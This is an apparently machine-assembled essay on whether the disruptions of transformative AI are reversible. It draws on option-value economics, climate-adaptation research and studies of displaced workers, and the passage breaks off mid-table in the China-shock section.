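# Whether the disruptions of transformative AI can be reversed

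## What it means for a disruption to be reversible

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic and political life on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the term this sense in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) explains that his definition depends on the size of the effects, so a system could count as transformative without resembling a human mind. People who expect such AI disagree about how lasting its disruptions would be. Some hold a view familiar from the economics of climate adaptation, that most of the harm comes from the change itself and fades as society adjusts. Others think AI could entrench wealth, power or dependence on machines in ways that later generations would struggle to undo. They disagree partly about the facts and partly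 about what it would mean to undo a disruption.

Suppose a tax office replaces its clerks with an AI system. In the first year, the system misreads unusual returns, refunds come late, and several thousand clerks look for other work. Ten years later, errors are rare, taxpayers have learned how to word an appeal, and most of the clerks have retired or found other jobs. The harm has shrunk a great deal, but the office has not gone back to its old state, because a machine still assesses the returns. These facts don't show whether people could restore the old state if they wished. That depends on whether anyone still knows how to assess a return by hand, whether the tax code has become too complicated for a person to apply, and who would have to agree.

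People can adapt to a disruption that is never reversed, even when reversing it is possible. In the twentieth century, many American cities removed their streetcar tracks and spread out along motorways. Residents bought cars, shops moved to where there was parking, and life became easy enough for anyone who could drive. The cities did not return to their earlier layout. A council could probably restore much of it by rezoning and rebuilding over several decades, but few would be willing to pay for it.

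The military junta that seized power in Argentina in 1976 gave way to an elected government in 1983. The political order returned to something like its earlier state, but the thousands of people the junta had killed could not be brought back. Whether Argentina undid the dictatorship therefore depends on which feature of the disruption is meant.

Adaptation means changes in skills, equipment, laws and habits that reduce the losses people suffer from a changed environment. An adjustment cost, such as late refunds, is a loss people suffer because society does not yet fit a change, and it shrinks as they adapt. A lasting cost is a loss that remains after adaptation is complete. For example, the country bears a lasting cost if the AI treats some kinds of taxpayer worse than the clerks did and no appeal or amendment ever corrects it. Reversal is the return of a changed feature of society to its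 earlier state, or near it. A society can eliminate its adjustment costs without reversing anything.

### Feature, time, cost and agent

In one sense nothing is reversible. Time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out, so a man who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good. A useful definition has to leave such losses out, and it has to be relative to four things:

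A change in society is reversible by a given agent if that agent can return the changed feature to its earlier state, or near it, within a given time and without sacrificing more than a given amount.

Without all four, two people can disagree about whether the same change at a tax office is reversible, and both be right.

The hardest choice is which feature must be restored. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Where a case falls depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and how well something else can replace what was lost. People who agree on every fact may still disagree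 about whether a replacement is adequate. For a finance minister who cares about function and wants correct assessments on time, a contractor with different software restores everything that mattered. But a taxpayer may think that the state owes anyone it accuses of fraud a hearing before a human official, which no software can restore.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if society can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its bad outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. A country that closes all its reactors meets the first condition but still has nuclear waste to guard. Likewise, if a finance ministry has replaced its clerks with AI, cancelling plans to extend the AI to customs and pensions would not restore the staff it lost.

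The definition includes "or near it" because complete reversal is a poor test. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* gives the example of wheat flour spilled on a floor, where most of the flour is easy to clean up but the last particle is virtually impossible to find. Hardly any change would count as reversible if every particle had to be recovered. A tax office with nine-tenths of its old staff and its old rules of appeal has, for most purposes, returned to its earlier state. Deciding how near is near enough takes judgement, and nobody would decide it the same way for offices as for lives.

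Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which varies with time. Restoring a clerical staff after six months takes some phone calls to the former clerks and a little back pay, but after fifteen years it requires founding a school to train new clerks.

### Cannot and will not

People most often leave out the agent, meaning whoever would undo the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include it by defining a change in society as practically irreversible when no group that wants to undo it has the determination, knowledge and means to do so. One of their examples is electricity. Trying to eliminate it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people, because healthcare and trade depend on it. This test for irreversibility is demanding, since a change fails it if even one capable group exists anywhere. The test also assumes that the group wants to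 undo the change.

Many arrangements last because the people who could end them prefer not to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century might shape the very long run, argues that the concept of "lock-in" (roughly, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before) should cover such cases. It counts among the central ones societies in which powerful people set things up in a certain way and keep them so indefinitely, even though they could change their minds. The essay's concern is that the word "lock-in" leaves these societies out, because it suggests a state that nobody can leave.

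Suppose the finance minister could restore the clerks within two years but refuses because the AI lets her see every bank account in the country. The minister can then reverse the change, but taxpayers cannot. Voters may have formal power over her, which comes from laws and offices, but they may not have actual power, which comes from wealth, force, organisation or being needed. This is an example of entrenchment, in which people or organisations that gain from a change act to keep it in place. The right remedy depends on whether a government is unable or unwilling to reverse a change. A reserve of trained clerks helps only a government that wants to go back but lacks the means.

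Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make practically irreversible change part of what "transformative" means, at every level of transformation. Accepting their definition means answering the question of reversal before looking at any evidence. Karnofsky defines the term by scale, which leaves the question open, so his definition is the better one to use. The two definitions are closer than they look, because a transition may be impossible to undo as a whole while many of its features remain reversible one by one. Nobody could have uninvented the steam engine, but people could still change who owned the engines, who taxed the owners and who could vote on the taxes.

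### What a way back is worth

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversibility should affect a decision even for someone who isn't averse to risk. The standard references are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. The typical case is a proposal to develop a wilderness whose value is uncertain now but will become clearer with later information. Development can't be undone, so preserving the wilderness has an option value, the value of being able to decide later, which a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

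The tax office can serve as a worked example, with invented figures. Replacing the clerks with the AI saves 10 million in the first year, and by the end of that year everybody will know whether the AI is sound. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is, which would be worth a further 50 million, and a 30 per cent chance that it is not, in which case keeping it would lose 100 million.

- If nobody can undo the replacement, its expected value is 10 + 35 − 30 = 15 million. A ministry that compares "replace" with "never replace" goes ahead.
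- If the ministry waits a year, it gives up the 10 million but replaces the clerks only if the AI is sound. That is worth 35 million, so waiting wins by 20.
- If the ministry can bring the clerks back at a cost of *c* million, replacing them at once is worth 45 − 0.3*c*. This beats waiting as long as *c* is below about 33.

So the case for delay depends on how hard it would be to go back after adopting the system. If going back is easy enough, there is no reason to delay. The case also depends on whether the ministry can learn more about the system without using it. If it can't, it will learn nothing by waiting a year, and a trial in one district looks better than either waiting or adopting the system everywhere.

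Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model every sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. If one does come, each sector that has adopted the new technology is unable to go back with probability η. When the damage is at least as large as the new technology's yield, a planner acting for society should adopt it in a sector only if

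```
αQ_N − Q_O  >  μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]
```

The left side is today's gain in output, which is the new technology's yield, αQ_N, minus the old one's, Q_O. On the right, μλ is the current rate at which the planner expects the disaster to arrive. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, namely the old output it can no longer produce plus the amount by which the new technology's damage (δ) exceeds its yield (α). The planner's discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N. All of the model's caution comes from irreversibility, because when η is zero the whole right side disappears and the planner adopts the new technology as soon as it yields more than the old, however probable the disaster.

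Two results follow that bear on AI. First, when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period. The damage grows with the technology's capability, while a short delay gives up only a small share of the very large future benefits. Second, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

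Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that if a government delays an oil project for five years, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have, and that loss cannot be undone. Gans (2024), writing about the best rate of AI adoption, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law. Acemoglu and Lensman's claim that short delays do little harm relies on a model with one representative household that lives for ever, so it leaves out patients who die the year before a treatment arrives. The model is good evidence that irreversibility justifies some delay, but much weaker evidence about how much.

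Option value also fails to capture one thing people mean by an irreversible loss. Sunstein describes a second conception, from environmental ethics, which concerns goods that are distinctive in kind, such as a species. He does not claim that these goods are infinitely valuable, only that other goods do not make up for them. The option-value conception supports paying a premium for flexibility, while the conception of distinctive loss is a way of thinking about what is at stake and does not favor any particular policy. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), describes losses for which nothing can restore the earlier state, or for which whatever can be done is not enough. When a dictatorship kills people, for example, compensating their families is not enough, and no revoking cost, however high, is the right measure of the loss.

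### How adaptation can close the way back

The main complication is that adapting to a change makes it easier to live with but can make it harder to reverse. Suppose a finance ministry gives its clerks' work to an AI. The ministry sells its regional offices, legislators write more detailed rules because clerks no longer have to remember them, and the clerks retire without anyone training successors. This is a case of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Increasing returns and the loss of skills both produce it. If the AI later became more expensive than clerks and the ministry still could not return to them, that would be hysteresis, an effect that persists after its cause has gone.

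Suppose the AI in the invented example proved unsound. At the end of the first year, keeping it would lose 100 million in all and removing it would cost 20 million, so the ministry should remove it. Instead, officials argue for five years about whether the errors are temporary. By then people have adapted and the remaining loss is only 40 million, but removal would cost 60 million. Keeping the system is now the right decision, but it leaves the country with a lasting cost of 40 million that it could once have avoided for 20 million. Falling harm is therefore poor evidence that a change is reversible, and is sometimes a sign that reversing it is becoming harder.

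Acemoglu and Lensman have a similar worry about schools. Once chatbots are in use across secondary education, it may be impossible to roll them back, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. But adapting to AI doesn't have to make it harder to reverse. A tax office that keeps a counter staffed by people for difficult cases reduces the harm to taxpayers and preserves the skills it would need to go back. The staff's wages are the cost of keeping that option open.

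The faster AI advances, the less time there is to reverse a disruption while doing so is still easy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very rapid AI progress would force, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance roughly threefold each year, and improvements made after training added perhaps another factor of three, by an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. The paper calculated that the combined effect was like scaling up training computation more than thirtyfold a year. Forecasts of when this will lead to general AI have shifted. In February 2025 the community forecast on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in mid-2030; by July 2026 the site's list of questions on artificial general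 intelligence showed October 2032, so the expected wait had grown longer. AI's use in the economy also depends on more than its capability. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, presents a conference volume in which Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited.

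Faster change affects reversal because people and most institutions, which keep to fixed calendars, would not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the technical and political history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people also thought and conferred ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner, and speed would make no difference to reversal. Evidence that a change does harm tends to come from an audit, an election or a cohort of pupils reaching their final examinations, and AI does little to speed up any of these. Yet an organisation can come to depend on a system as fast as it installs it. The bottlenecks that Jones describes would help, because an office that takes ten years to replace its clerks has most of that time to discover problems while some of the clerks still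 work there.

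## Costs that fade as society adapts: the argument from climate change

In the 1990s, economists estimating the cost of a warmer climate disagreed about what farmers would do. Early assessments calculated how much less each field would yield if farmers kept planting the same crops in the same places. Critics replied that farmers would switch crops, and that cold regions would gain while hot ones lost. Quiggin and Horowitz (2003) argued in *Costs of adjustment to climate change* that neither side had measured the cost of moving from the old pattern of farming to the new one, and that this makes up most of the cost of climate change. On this view, a disruption does most of its harm while it is under way. If that is right about the climate, and if AI resembles the climate in the relevant ways, most of the harm from AI should fade too.

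### Three pictures of a farmer

Early assessments assumed that farmers would not adjust, so a farmer who grows wheat today would keep growing it however the climate changed. Robert Mendelsohn, William Nordhaus and Daigee Shaw called this the "dumb-farmer scenario" in 1994 and assumed full adjustment instead. They estimated how the rent that land earns in its most profitable use varies with the climate, and concluded that warming of 5°F (2.8°C) would change American farmland rents by between a loss of 4.9 per cent and a gain of 1.2 per cent. This kind of estimate compares today's farms with those of an imaginary country that has always been warmer, where every farmer already grows the right crop and every silo is already in the right place.

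In *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture*, a short comment on that paper, Quiggin and Horowitz (1999) observed that the no-adjustment picture treats adjustment as infinitely expensive, so it gives an upper bound on the cost of warming, while the full-adjustment picture treats adjustment as free, so it gives a lower bound. Each gives the same cost whether the temperature rises 5°F by next year or a hundredth of a degree a year over 500 years. They also found that the original paper's fitted equations implied that American farmland would be most valuable with an average July temperature of about −68°F, which makes the equations a poor guide to climates outside the range of the data. Mendelsohn and his colleagues later said that revised versions of their model no longer had this problem.

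Quiggin and Horowitz themselves describe farmers as adjusting over time. They use "capital" broadly, for anything a farming region can't change in the medium term, including silos, irrigation systems and established ways of growing a crop. This capital can't be moved, so when the climate changes, people build new capital where it has become useful, and the old capital loses its value before it wears out.

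### Why gains and losses cancel but adjustment costs do not

An invented example shows why assuming full adjustment gives such small numbers. Five farming regions of equal size have average temperatures of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25°C. Crops do best at 17.5°C, and output falls at the same rate whether a region is hotter or colder than that. Then every region warms by 5°C. The two coldest regions gain, the two hottest lose, and the middle one produces as much as before, because it has gone from 2.5 degrees too cold to 2.5 degrees too hot. The regions are now at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30°C, so the only change to the set of temperatures is that 30°C has replaced 5°C. A region produces the same amount at either temperature, so total output is unchanged.

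The total is a small difference between large gains and large losses, so modest changes in the assumptions can reverse its sign. If crops did best at 15°C instead, the same warming would cause a net loss. The gains and losses also cancel only in the total, so a farmer in Mali doesn't benefit from a better harvest in Sweden unless someone shares the gains with her.

Adjustment costs don't cancel, because nobody has a negative one. Farmers in the cold region have to build silos and farmers in the hot region have to abandon them. Quiggin and Horowitz write the cost of warming as a sum of two parts:

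```
cost of warming = [V*(0) − V*(δ)] + [V*(δ) − V**(δ)]
```

Here δ is the amount of warming in each period. V* is the value of all present and future output if capital could move freely to wherever the climate suits it, and V** is the value when it can't. The first bracket is the loss that remains after full adjustment, and the second is the adjustment cost. What separates V** from V* is a limit on how fast capital can shrink:

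```
K(t) ≥ (1 − γ) × K(t−1)
```

Each year, a region's stock of a given kind of capital, K, can fall by at most the share γ that wears out. If the climate changes slowly enough that no stock has to shrink faster than this, the adjustment cost is zero. Above that speed, the cost rises more than in proportion to the speed, so a year of rapid change followed by a year of little change costs more than two years of average change. When regional gains and losses cancel out, adjustment costs are the whole cost of warming.

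Even slow warming can make long-lived structures less useful before they wear out. Warming of 2.5°C over 50 years would shift the zone where grain grows about 500 kilometres away from the equator, or 10 kilometres a year. An Australian silo serves farms within about 25 kilometres, so a silo at the edge of the zone would be in the wrong place within three years, although silos last for decades. Quiggin and Horowitz roughly estimate that if half of all silos needed early replacement, the long-run capital cost of storing grain would rise by 50 per cent. Changes in rainfall could also affect dams, because engineers designed existing dams for current conditions. Less rain would make a dam less useful and more rain could make it unsafe, although rainfall in a warmer world may be no worse for dams on average.

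Some of the adjustment costs that Quiggin and Horowitz list would not fade. They include species that die out because the climate changes faster than an ecosystem can adapt. Slower warming might have spared those species, but they will not come back once the warming stops. Quiggin and Horowitz also set aside disasters such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheets, which they thought improbable but very expensive.

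### What speed does to the loss

A second invented example distinguishes three kinds of change. Suppose a disruption lowers national income below the level it would reach if society were fully adapted to its new circumstances, and suppose adaptation closes 20 per cent of this gap each year. The table shows the gap in percentage points, counting each year's new shock in full.

| Year | One shock of 10 points | A new shock of 2 points every year | Shocks that double each year, starting at 1 point |
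|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 26 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 106 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 9.1 | impossible |

The single shock fades to about 1 point in ten years. With a steady stream of shocks, the loss climbs towards 10 points and stays there even though people keep adapting, because at that level adaptation removes 2 points a year and the next shock adds 2 more. If the shocks keep doubling, the calculated loss grows without limit. By the seventh year it exceeds the whole of national income, which is impossible, so something would have to change before then.

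Faster adaptation helps much more when shocks are steady than when they keep growing. If society closed 40 per cent of the gap each year, the standing loss from steady shocks would halve to 5 points. But if the shocks doubled every year, the loss would eventually double every year too, though it would be somewhat smaller than with slower adaptation.

Even a small lasting component can add substantially to the loss. If 0.6 points of each 2-point shock never faded, the loss after twenty years would be about 19 points instead of about 10, and it would keep rising by 0.6 points a year. A country could still grow richer every year while the loss grew, because the loss is the gap between its income and what that income could be.

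### Heat, dust and maize

The example assumes that adaptation is steady, but the best-documented success was far from steady. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2015) studied deaths in the United States by state and month from 1900 to 2004. They compared unusually hot months with the norm for the same state and time of year, reasoning that such deviations are close to random. A day averaging above 80°F (27°C) caused about 70 per cent fewer deaths late in the century than it had earlier, or 75 per cent fewer according to the published version (Barreca and colleagues, 2016). The country has about 14,000 fewer deaths a year than it would if hot days were still as dangerous as they were before 1960.

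Almost all of the improvement came after 1960, when air conditioning spread through American homes. Barreca and colleagues found that air conditioning explained essentially the whole decline, and they detected no contribution from electrification or the number of doctors. Nobody assigned air conditioners at random, so some other change could have been responsible. But the other evidence fits air conditioning as the cause. States with more of it did no better on cooler days, the elderly benefited most, and deaths from heart and lung disease fell while deaths from car accidents did not.

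Americans adapted little to heat for sixty years, then a great deal over the next forty. A forecaster in 1955 who extrapolated from the record would have concluded that they couldn't adapt. The study is also only indirect evidence about a changing climate, because people were adapting to heat they had always had. Adapting also made them more dependent on electricity. Air conditioning raised the average household's electricity use by 11.6 per cent, and it offers no protection during a power failure.

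The American Dust Bowl is a harder case for the view that costs fade, because the losses persisted after the shock ended. Drought and ploughing in the 1930s exposed the soil of the Great Plains to the wind, and by the 1940s many areas had lost more than three-quarters of their topsoil. In *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, Hornbeck (2012) compared heavily eroded counties with less eroded ones in the same state that had looked similar before 1930. Between 1930 and 1940, the value of farmland fell by 30 per cent in the most eroded counties and by 17 per cent in moderately eroded ones, relative to counties with little erosion.

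Land prices reflect what buyers expect the land to earn later. If buyers had expected farmers to recover by changing how they farmed, prices would have fallen less than farm income did in the first years. From this comparison, and from the revenues of later decades, Hornbeck calculated that adjustments in farming recovered less than 25 per cent of the initial loss. Government advisers had told farmers to turn wheat fields into hay and pasture, which erosion harmed less, but through the 1950s farmers in the eroded counties had hardly done so. Hornbeck found some evidence that they adjusted faster where they could borrow. His figures compare counties with each other, so they don't give the total cost of the Dust Bowl. The Great Depression may have slowed the farmers' response.

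People adjusted mainly by leaving. *Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land*, a later study of where they went, cites Hornbeck's figure that population in the most eroded counties fell by 12 per cent relative to less eroded ones. In *Dust Bowl Migrants*, Hornbeck found that the disaster had only modestly affected average wages in 1939. So the loss was lasting for landowners and apparently much smaller for the average wage-earner. But average wages don't capture what it was like to lose a farm and a town, and figures from one year can't show how the migrants fared later.

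Evidence on modern crops is mostly discouraging. If farmers adapt to heat, a decade of gradual warming should reduce yields less than the same extra heat in a single unusual summer. Burke and Emerick (2016) made this comparison for American agriculture in *Adaptation to Climate Change* and found that longer-run adaptation had offset less than half of the damage from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. One possible reason is that farmers couldn't tell that the climate had changed. Quiggin and Horowitz describe farmers in a run of dry seasons who must decide whether to sell their farms or stay without knowing if the rains will return, and a wrong decision either way is expensive.

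*Growth and adaptation to climate change in the long run* (2025), a study from the London School of Economics, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by fitting a model of the world economy in which people can change what they eat, how many children they have, what they invent and how much land they farm. In the model, adaptation has been highly effective at protecting food production, but it has slowed economic development by keeping resources in farming that would otherwise have gone into manufacturing and services. Harvest data alone would not show this slowdown. The result depends on the model being right about what would have happened without warming, which nobody can observe. It doesn't directly contradict Burke and Emerick, because a country can maintain its food supply by farming more land even if each field remains just as vulnerable to heat.

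The broadest check is *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether the same change in climate does less harm than it used to. It covers 21 outcomes from around the world, such as crop yields, deaths, crime and national income, each with at least twenty years of data. The harm from a given change in climate fell significantly for six outcomes and rose for five. For the other ten, the researchers could not rule out a meaningful change in either direction. Some of the six improvements had slowed or begun to reverse.

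*Economic development is key to addressing climate change* replies that most of these outcomes have been improving anyway. Brazilian cereal yields, for example, have more than tripled in fifty years, even though Brazilian crops may have become more sensitive to heat. In *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, Pielke concludes from joint work with the same group that adaptation, above all through economic development, drives many climate-sensitive outcomes more than the climate does. Both sides can be right, since a Brazilian farmer may harvest three times as much as his grandfather did and still lose a larger share of the crop in a hot year. The reply is a good answer to whether people are better off, but not to whether they have adapted to the disruption, because growth can outweigh a loss without removing it.

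### Whether warming leaves a lasting loss

Quiggin and Horowitz's claim that adjustment costs are most of the total depends on the loss after full adjustment being small. Later work on national income casts doubt on that assumption. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) uses data for 1960 to 2019 to track countries' output after an unexpectedly warm year. In a hot country, with an average temperature of 25°C, an extra degree lowered output by about 1 per cent that year and by slightly more five years later. The loss lasted partly because the warmth itself tends to persist.

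To extend this to permanent warming, they used a model in which each country's technology builds partly on its own past technology and partly on the world's best. If a country learned nothing from abroad, permanent warming could slow its growth forever. If it drew only on foreign technology, its income would drop at once and then grow as fast as everyone else's. In the realistic case, where a country draws on both, its growth rate falls for more than a decade and then recovers, but its income stays permanently below where it would have been.

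Nath and colleagues project that 3.7°C of warming would leave world output 8 to 13 per cent lower in 2099 than it would be without warming. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose 21 per cent, while Europe would gain about 0.6 per cent. Sub-Saharan Africa's loss would be 5 per cent if warming lowered output only in the year it happened, and 88 per cent if it slowed growth permanently. The range is wide because there are only a few decades of data from which to estimate effects over a century.

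In *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*, a review revised in January 2026, Bilal and Stock (2025) conclude that the evidence favours a persistent fall in the level of output of about 2 to 3 per cent for each permanent degree of warming. But they add that estimating the long-run effect requires theory and judgement as well as data, and they describe research on the macroeconomics of adaptation as in its infancy. In one model they review, crop losses would be three times larger if farmers could not switch crops. This is hard to reconcile with Burke and Emerick's result, and Bilal and Stock do not resolve the conflict.

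The argument that gains and losses cancel out looks weaker too. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated that a degree of global warming lowers world output by more than 20 per cent in the long run. Most earlier studies had used each country's own temperature, a method that Bilal and Stock report gives about 3 per cent. They attribute most of the difference to warmer oceans and extreme weather. There is no reason for such losses to cancel, because no region benefits from hurricanes as cold regions benefit from warmth. The 20 per cent estimate should still be treated with caution, because it rests on a single history of world temperature and output. Another well-known estimate, published by Kotz and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024 and relied on by central banks, is no longer usable because they retracted the study in December 2025. According to the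 Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they will submit a new version for review. Bloomberg, in *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025), reported that their corrections had pointed to smaller losses than the original.

Quiggin and Horowitz were probably right that the speed of change matters, but it probably doesn't account for most of the cost. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because a loss that persists for ten years might still be fading too slowly for anyone to notice.

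### Whether the premises hold for AI

The argument holds for AI only if a fully adapted society is no worse off than the old one, the change slows down, new capital replaces old capital as it wears out, nobody blocks the adjustment, and people can afford it.

The climate argument bases its premise that adapted societies are no worse off on a rough symmetry between hot and cold regions. AI has no similar symmetry. If it raises output as much as its developers hope, the total after adjustment could be a large gain, which would make the case for optimism stronger than it is for the climate. As with the climate, though, a total can hide who lost. Sweden could in principle compensate Mali for a bad harvest. But if a government uses AI to police its citizens so closely that it no longer needs to care how they vote, its gain in power does nothing to make up for what the voters lose. Their loss isn't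 an adjustment cost, since it could continue after everyone had got used to it.

The rapid growth of AI's inputs and capabilities is weak evidence about whether the disruption of work and government will slow down, because offices install systems at their own pace. The disruption of jobs also has a limit, because once AI has taken over every task it can do better, it has no more to take over. So the doubling shocks in the invented example would eventually stop, and the temporary part of the loss would then fade. If they stopped after the sixth year, the loss would peak at 53 points and take another ten years to fall below 6. The view that costs fade would be correct in the end, but people would make many decisions in the years around the peak, and some of those might be hard to reverse. AI could also speed up adaptation, for instance by helping people retrain, which would lower the peak but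 not prevent one if the shocks grew fast enough.

The premise about capital holds for equipment, since software and computers rarely last as long as silos, but it is less secure for skills. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of the people in an occupation retire each year. An occupation that AI shrinks by 2 per cent a year can therefore decline through retirement alone, without anyone losing a job. If AI shrinks it by 10 per cent a year, then after ten years it needs only 35 per cent of the original workforce, while about 75 per cent have yet to retire. The difference, 40 per cent of the original workforce, have to find other work, and how well they recover depends partly on the labour market. Laws don't wear out at all (in the model, their γ is zero), so a tax code or an electoral system written for an earlier economy stays in force until somebody changes it.

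Quiggin and Horowitz assume a planner who moves capital to wherever it is most useful, and no such planner exists. Bilal and Stock review a model by Fried in which federal disaster aid encourages Americans to keep building where storms strike, which offsets the effect of subsidies for protecting buildings. Nobody in that case intends to prevent adaptation, but with AI some people might. A company that supplies a government's systems gains when the government finds it hard to stop using them, and people who benefit from an arrangement often defend it.

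Even people who all want to adjust may fight over who pays. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this point about the climate in *One worry I have about the costs of climate change* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Losing 5 per cent of world output by 2100 might only delay that year's living standards until 2102, but people would also use up time, money and goodwill deciding whether the burden falls on cities or the countryside, and whether to raise taxes or cut spending. In a standard model of such contests, people competing for a prize of $1 million may together spend up to $1 million trying to win it. Cowen doubts that the waste would be that large, though he doesn't measure it. The problem may be worse with AI, because people would also compete over its gains, which could be very large. His worry also suggests that a rich society can adapt badly. A government that could afford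 to retrain workers might spend ten years arguing about whether to tax AI companies or their customers to pay for it.

AI seems to differ most from a natural disaster in whether people can afford to adapt. Drought and erosion destroyed wealth on the Plains, whereas AI would probably create it, so society as a whole should have the money to adapt. But the people who need to adapt may not have that money. Families in the hottest American states could buy air conditioners after 1960 because most of them still had wages. A clerk who has lost her job is more like a wheat farmer with eroded land in 1936. Retraining might pay for itself in five years, as switching to pasture might have done for the farmer, but she needs money to live on in the meantime, and a bank has little reason to lend it to her.

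## Whether workers and places recover from economic shocks

When a town's main factory closes, the town can recover even if the factory's workers never do. New firms arrive, school-leavers take the jobs, and after twenty years the employment rate looks normal, but a former machinist may have spent most of those years stacking shelves for two-thirds of his old wage. Workers can also recover better than the place does, as in the Dust Bowl, which did lasting harm to farmland values but apparently much less to average wages.

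A person has recovered when she earns about what she would have earned without the shock. A place has recovered when its employment and incomes match those of similar places the shock didn't hit. A later cohort, meaning people who start work after the shock, has recovered when its members do as well as they would have done without it. Losses from a shock can fade from a country's statistics because people adapt or because the people who bore them retire, and an average doesn't show how much of the change comes from each.

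### People who lose their jobs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the standard study of mass layoffs, uses the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer. It compares those who left firms in distress with those who kept their jobs. Years later, the workers who had left were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Even those who found work at similar firms lost a good deal. The focus on firms in distress matters because a healthy firm that dismisses one person may be dismissing its worst worker, whereas a firm that closes a plant dismisses good and bad workers alike.

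Layoffs reduce workers' lifetime earnings much more when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated that American men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost lifetime earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

Most of these workers could still look for another employer who wanted their skills, but telephone operators in the 1920s often could not. In 1920, an operator, almost always a young white woman, usually connected an American's call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, which let callers dial for themselves.

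AT&T switched to dial one city at a time, and similar cities sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this variation in *Answering the Call of Automation* to estimate how automation affected telephone operators. They followed women from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their surnames. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

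Ten years later, women who had been operators at 26 or older were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all if their city had automated its telephone service. The effect was smaller and less certain for younger operators. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. A government survey at the time followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

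These effects might be larger today. Many women in the 1920s left paid work within a few years anyway, so losing a job hurt them less than it would hurt someone who expects to work until 65.

### Places that recover without their workers

American factory towns faced a larger shock after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *Comments and Discussion*, a response to a study of the shock's long-run effects, Bertrand (2021) wrote that laid-off workers generally did not move to places with better jobs. Economists had expected them to move, which would have spread the losses thinly across the country.

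That study, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), compared commuting zones (areas within which people both live and work) whose industries faced more competition from China with zones that faced less. The growth in Chinese competition levelled off in 2010, so the study could look for a recovery over most of the following decade. In 2019 the more exposed zones still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower incomes per person. Even after accounting for cheaper Chinese goods, real incomes fell for 6.3 per cent of Americans, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*.

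A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), revised the earlier findings by adding records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. To separate the effects of China's rise from those of changes in American demand, it used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict each zone's exposure. The table compares a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average with an average one. Except in the last row, the figures are percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

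| Effect of greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
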